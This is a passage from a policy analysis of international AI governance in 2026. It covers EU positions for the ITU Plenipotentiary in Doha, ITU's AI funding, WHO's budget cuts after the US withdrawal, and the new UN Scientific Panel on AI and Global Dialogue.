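The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), agreed in June, sets out EU governments' position for the Doha conference. They want ITU to stay within its mandate, avoid duplicating other organizations, and make decisions consistent with frameworks such as the AI Act. They support its work with UN agencies on trustworthy uses of AI, for example through the AI for Good conferences, but don't ask it to write tests for general AI systems. Europe already has its own standards bodies for the AI Act and takes part in the work of ISO and IEC, so it has little to gain from a third set of tests.

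Developing countries put more weight on access. At the 2024 assembly, African states asked members to address discriminatory access to technologies such as AI (African Telecommunication Union, *Proposed modifications to Resolution 69*, 2024). Both ITU resolutions on AI reflect this concern, with instructions to share information with developing countries and advise them. A ministry with no one who can test an AI system benefits more from a course or an adviser than from another document.

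A wider ITU mandate would still appeal to these countries. A small state has the same vote as the United States or China, and it can follow AI, satellites and phone networks through one organization. African states were also ready to reopen parts of ITU's remit. Two days before the conference, a group of them filed a proposal on the review of the International Telecommunication Regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. But equal votes don't give countries equal influence over a test standard, because most of the decisions are made during drafting, which requires engineers.

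The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, made the most detailed case against expansion. As a sector member, it could attend the conference as an observer but not vote. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) supports ITU studies of AI if they are "scoped to ITU's technical remit" and coordinated with work elsewhere. The Internet Society mainly fears that governments would use ITU to take over some decisions about internet protocols, which engineers write in open groups that anyone can join without paying.

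In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organizations proposed at ITU a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, which they called New IP. European governments, American officials and internet engineers objected, and by the end of 2020 the proposal had stalled. Western members can stop a Chinese draft at ITU when they think it threatens something they care about. They did not stop the F.748 AI tests, which suggests that they considered the tests harmless or unimportant.

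The Internet Society's argument is weaker for AI evaluation than for the internet. Open groups already run the internet well, so a larger role for ITU there would put a working system at risk. No open group has an agreed test for dangerous AI capabilities, so ITU would not be displacing one. The better objection is that ITU has no means of running such a test.

### Money at ITU

ITU requested extra money for AI in March 2026, but the public report on the request gives no amount and refers to a separate document. The Council met from 28 April to 8 May, when delegates heard an update on AI and approved the operational plan for 2027 (ITU, 2026).

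The request conflicted with the position of EU governments, which want zero nominal growth in the contributory unit, the fixed sum on which each state's payment is based. With inflation of 1% a year, the CHF 113.2 million that member states are due to pay in 2026 would lose about CHF 4.4 million of its value over four years. ITU would have to fund new AI work through sponsorship, grants from individual governments or cuts elsewhere.

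More than 40 ITU staff already coordinate AI activities, many of which are conferences, competitions and training that attract sponsors. Few sponsors would pay for a secret test set, because it can't be publicized and some likely sponsors sell the systems it would test. A donor government or a foundation is a more plausible funder, as Fondation Botnar was for the health focus group.

### WHO without the United States

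WHO's limits are mostly financial. It has no equivalent of Resolution 214 restricting its AI work to one industry. Its constitution gives it a broad role in health, and in 2020 its member states endorsed a global strategy on digital health, which they have since extended to 2027.

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. In his order, President Trump blamed WHO's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic, its failure to reform and undue political influence from member states, and complained that the United States paid far more than China. Supporters can add that the government is free to spend the money on health projects it controls directly. WHO rejected the criticism and said it hoped the United States would reconsider.

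The United States had been WHO's largest funder, giving about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023 combined. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In November 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. Other members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, which replaced only part of the lost funding.

These cuts matter for AI because American money helped pay for the 2021 tuberculosis guideline that recommended X-ray software. WHO was slow to recheck the products even before the cuts, but it completed its second review in 2025 while planning them, so the work has not stopped. Donor-funded tests will probably continue for tuberculosis, which has large donors, and come more slowly for diseases without them.

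American regulators and companies still have other ways to influence medical AI standards. The FDA belongs to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose guidance companies already follow. Leaving WHO therefore does little to reduce US influence over how medical AI is tested in the American market, but it removes a member with a lot of expertise from the organization that poorer countries rely on.

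### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's newest AI bodies cover a wider subject than ITU but have fewer powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, and their job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others exchange views, and its co-chairs summarize the discussion.

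UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for the panel at the time of India's AI summit in February 2026, saying that "policy cannot be built on guesswork" (Common Dreams). That month the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel first met online on 3 March and planned to meet in Madrid in April. Its first report was due at the opening Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Neither body can issue a test, and the report may not prescribe policy, so it could not require anyone to use one. The panel could still help testers by comparing existing evidence, such as evidence on whether benchmark scores predict how a model behaves in use, or how often automated graders are wrong. The safety institutes have published data on grader errors,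 and a review by experts from many more countries might persuade governments that distrust the institutes' membership.

In Geneva that week, a session at the WSIS Forum, a UN conference on the information society, covered indicators for gender equality in AI governance, according to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). These indicators measure what governments do about AI, so testers can't use them to score a model.

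ITU helps run both new bodies in a joint secretariat with UNESCO and the UN's technology office. It therefore works on AI governance at the General Assembly's request, although its own members have largely confined its AI resolutions to telecoms. The American ban on support for AI governance would have put ITU's instructions from its members in conflict with the General Assembly's request. The General Assembly has scheduled the next Dialogue for New York in 2027.
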